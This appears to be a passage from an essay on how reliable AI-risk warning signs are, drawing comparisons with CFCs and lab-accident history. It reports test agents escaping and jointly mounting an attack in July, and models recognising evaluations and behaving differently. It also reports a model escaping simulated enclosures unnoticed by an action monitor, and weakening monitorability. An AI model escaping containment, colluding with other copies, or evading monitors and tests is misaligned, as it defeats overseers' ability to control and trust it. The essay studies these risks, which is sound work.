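| Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview | April | One model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's training pause | July | One company's training | OpenAI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" petition | July | Nothing | – |
| AISI's pause in testing | August | AISI's own riskiest tests | AISI |
| Amodei's call to slow down | September | Nothing | – |
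| US–China hotline | September | Nothing; it is for sharing reports | Either government |
| Anthropic's training delay | Disclosed 30 November | One company's next training run | Anthropic |

Every actual restriction in the table was self-imposed, and none creates a legal duty for a competitor. Public statements also came faster than expensive action. Amodei's essay appeared 53 days after OpenAI identified its models, and the disclosure of Anthropic's delay came 79 days later.

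*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay very substantial in so close a race. A reader points out in a comment that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work, which may be a larger sacrifice.

Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress. The United States is not that many years ahead of China, so Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei and Lifland agree that there are warning signs but disagree about how long safety work will take and whether China would cooperate,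 and neither the July attack nor METR's estimate can settle those questions.

### How reliable are the indicators?

The signs of 2026 can be judged by their hit rate, false-alarm rate, lead time and independence from one another.

One year of incidents is too little to calculate a hit rate, but a few warnings did come true. In early 2026, METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized operations, though not ones that could withstand serious security measures, according to PulseAugur's news summary, *METR*. METR published this in May, about two months before the Hugging Face attack. The warning came only partly true, because the attack was larger than the operations METR described and a somewhat different kind of event.

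Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had personally predicted that models would score 32% on a difficult mathematics test, FrontierMath, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic either, writes Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.)

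If forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, a trigger that depends on what a company expects will go off late. Superforecasters in the tournament also put the risk of extinction far lower than AI experts did. The record of underestimating progress is a reason to give that lower figure less weight than the superforecasters' general record would suggest, although underestimating what AI will be able to do is a different mistake from underestimating how dangerous it will be.

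The hit rate can also fall when models recognize that they are being tested. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. They may be safer, or may have behaved well because they noticed the test. In the earlier example, the hit rate was 60%, and a clean result lowered the probability of danger from 0.5% to about 0.2%. If dangerous models recognize half the tests and behave well in those, the hit rate falls to 30%, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 0.4%.

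Saturated tests have the opposite problem, a high **false-alarm rate**. Once nearly every new model passes a test of dangerous skills, passing no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. If the test gives a warning for 95% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones, a warning raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 0.5% to only about 0.6%. The Anthropic report that wunan doubted also described all of its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation.

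Trends can give false alarms too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen simply because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

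It is too early to call any of the 2026 restrictions a false alarm. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the early-warning threshold had already been crossed. An early warning should come before the danger does, so a crossed threshold is not in itself evidence that the current models are dangerous.

Lead time is getting harder to protect because some of the best warning signs are weakening. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and another program can check it for signs of trouble. In May, AISI predicted that this kind of oversight would erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

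The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports some of AISI's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated enclosures while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

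The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest enclosure, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The researchers were also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The result shows that a monitor raising no alarm is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was a year earlier, but not that models usually evade monitoring.

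Independence may be the weakest point. Cotra's and Mowshowitz's articles about the acceleration, and most of the news stories, draw on the same METR report, so treating them as separate confirmations would count one set of data several times. METR showed some independence from AI companies in May, when it said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But METR depends on companies for access, and they can decide what it publishes.

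Anthropic's redactions in METR's November report are one example. To show how much an omission can matter, Brinsa reports that one indicator in Anthropic's private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, by METR's calculation. METR suggested that calling this "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it less than two. Writing about Anthropic's own risk reports, Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

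The July attack is better evidence in this respect, because Hugging Face detected it on its own servers and announced it before OpenAI did.

### Is there a predicted mechanism, as with CFCs?

The closest AI equivalent to the 1974 argument about CFCs is the argument that AI will speed up AI research until people lose control of AI. In both arguments, the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

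| Link | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does much of the work of AI research | Reported: Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code |
| This makes researchers much faster | Staff say so; trials are inconclusive |
| Models therefore improve faster | Estimated at one company, about twofold, mostly because of AI |
| Faster improvement keeps feeding on itself | Calculated only |
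| People lose control of the resulting systems | Argued, with the 2026 incidents as partial evidence |

The table has more measurements than biologists had for recombinant DNA in 1974, so the argument deserves more weight than an unsupported disaster scenario. Economists have begun to model the fourth link. In July, METR published a summary of one such study, on whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself.

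The comparison with ozone fails because the quantities that determine AI progress keep changing. Chlorine destroys ozone by the same reactions at the same speeds every year, so each new measurement permanently improved the forecast. The help researchers get from AI changes with every model, and nobody knows how quickly useful ideas will become harder to find. There is also less time to correct mistakes in AI forecasts. Estimates of future ozone loss doubled and then fell over eight years, but the damage was not expected for decades, so chemists had time to revise their forecasts. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which may be wrong, leads to superintelligence within a year.

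### Experiments on systems that may notice them

Safety tests of AI models correspond to the experiments in which researchers fed bacteria to mice and injected nanotubes. AISI's replay of its July incident is a good example because the researchers changed one piece of information, whether the target was real, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed.

An AI model may recognize a test and behave differently in it, which a laboratory mouse cannot do, so a negative result is less reassuring than the polyoma experiment was. The result also goes out of date faster. The conclusion that a laboratory strain of bacteria was harmless still held years later, but a test of one Claude model may be a poor guide to a model released a few months after it.

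People sued to stop the polyoma test in 1977 because they feared that the experiment itself would cause the harm, and here the comparison is uncomfortably close. The bacteria did not escape, but the Hugging Face attack was a safety test that did. A worst-case test needs the safeguards off, which is when an accident is most dangerous. AISI's pause was a reasonable precaution, but as in 1977, it delayed the gathering of evidence, this time by several weeks.

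### Who runs the monitoring station?

The British team at Halley in Antarctica measured ozone the same way for decades without knowing what it would find. AI has several series of this kind. METR regularly estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length was originally doubling about every seven months. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It warned that the tasks covered only coding, which gets disproportionate attention from companies. So a public measurement had shown faster progress months before METR's November report, although it could not show the cause.

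The instrument at Halley could keep measuring on the same scale, whereas AI researchers have to replace tests when models start to score nearly full marks. Joining the old series of results to the new one can create or hide a change in the trend.

The bigger difference is that AI developers own the readings. It is as if a CFC manufacturer had run the Halley station, published its readings a few months late and left out the ones its competitors could use. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and was otherwise no faster than before. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

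### An accident record without independent accidents

The 2026 incidents are the start of an accident record for AI, which is in some ways more informative than the record for laboratories working with dangerous viruses. The feared behaviour occurred in 2026, whereas the accidents that led to the 2014 research pause involved pathogens other than the ones people feared. Investigators also had transcripts, including much of the agents' written reasoning, while most laboratory infections have no identified cause.

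But there is still too little data to calculate how often agents misbehave. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the July test, so the 1,200 that joined the message board were a small minority. Nobody has published a comparable count for all the tests at all the companies, including those in which agents had a similar opportunity and didn't take it. If reported incidents increase, it could mean that models are behaving worse, that companies are running more tests, or that companies started looking for incidents after July.

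Even an accurate estimate of how often each agent misbehaves would be misleading. Lipsitch and Inglesby could multiply a laboratory's yearly risk by the number of laboratories because an infection at one does not make an infection at another more likely. Copies of the same AI model tend to make the same mistake, and in July they also persuaded each other. Hundreds moved from other projects to the attack within hours of the first success. A record of single agents misbehaving in small ways could therefore look reassuring until many misbehaved together.

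The speed of AI development also limits what we can learn from the record. Gryphon Scientific's team had eight months to assess the risks of altered viruses, and the viruses did not become more capable during that time. METR and Redwood took 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure to explain one attack in outline. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.
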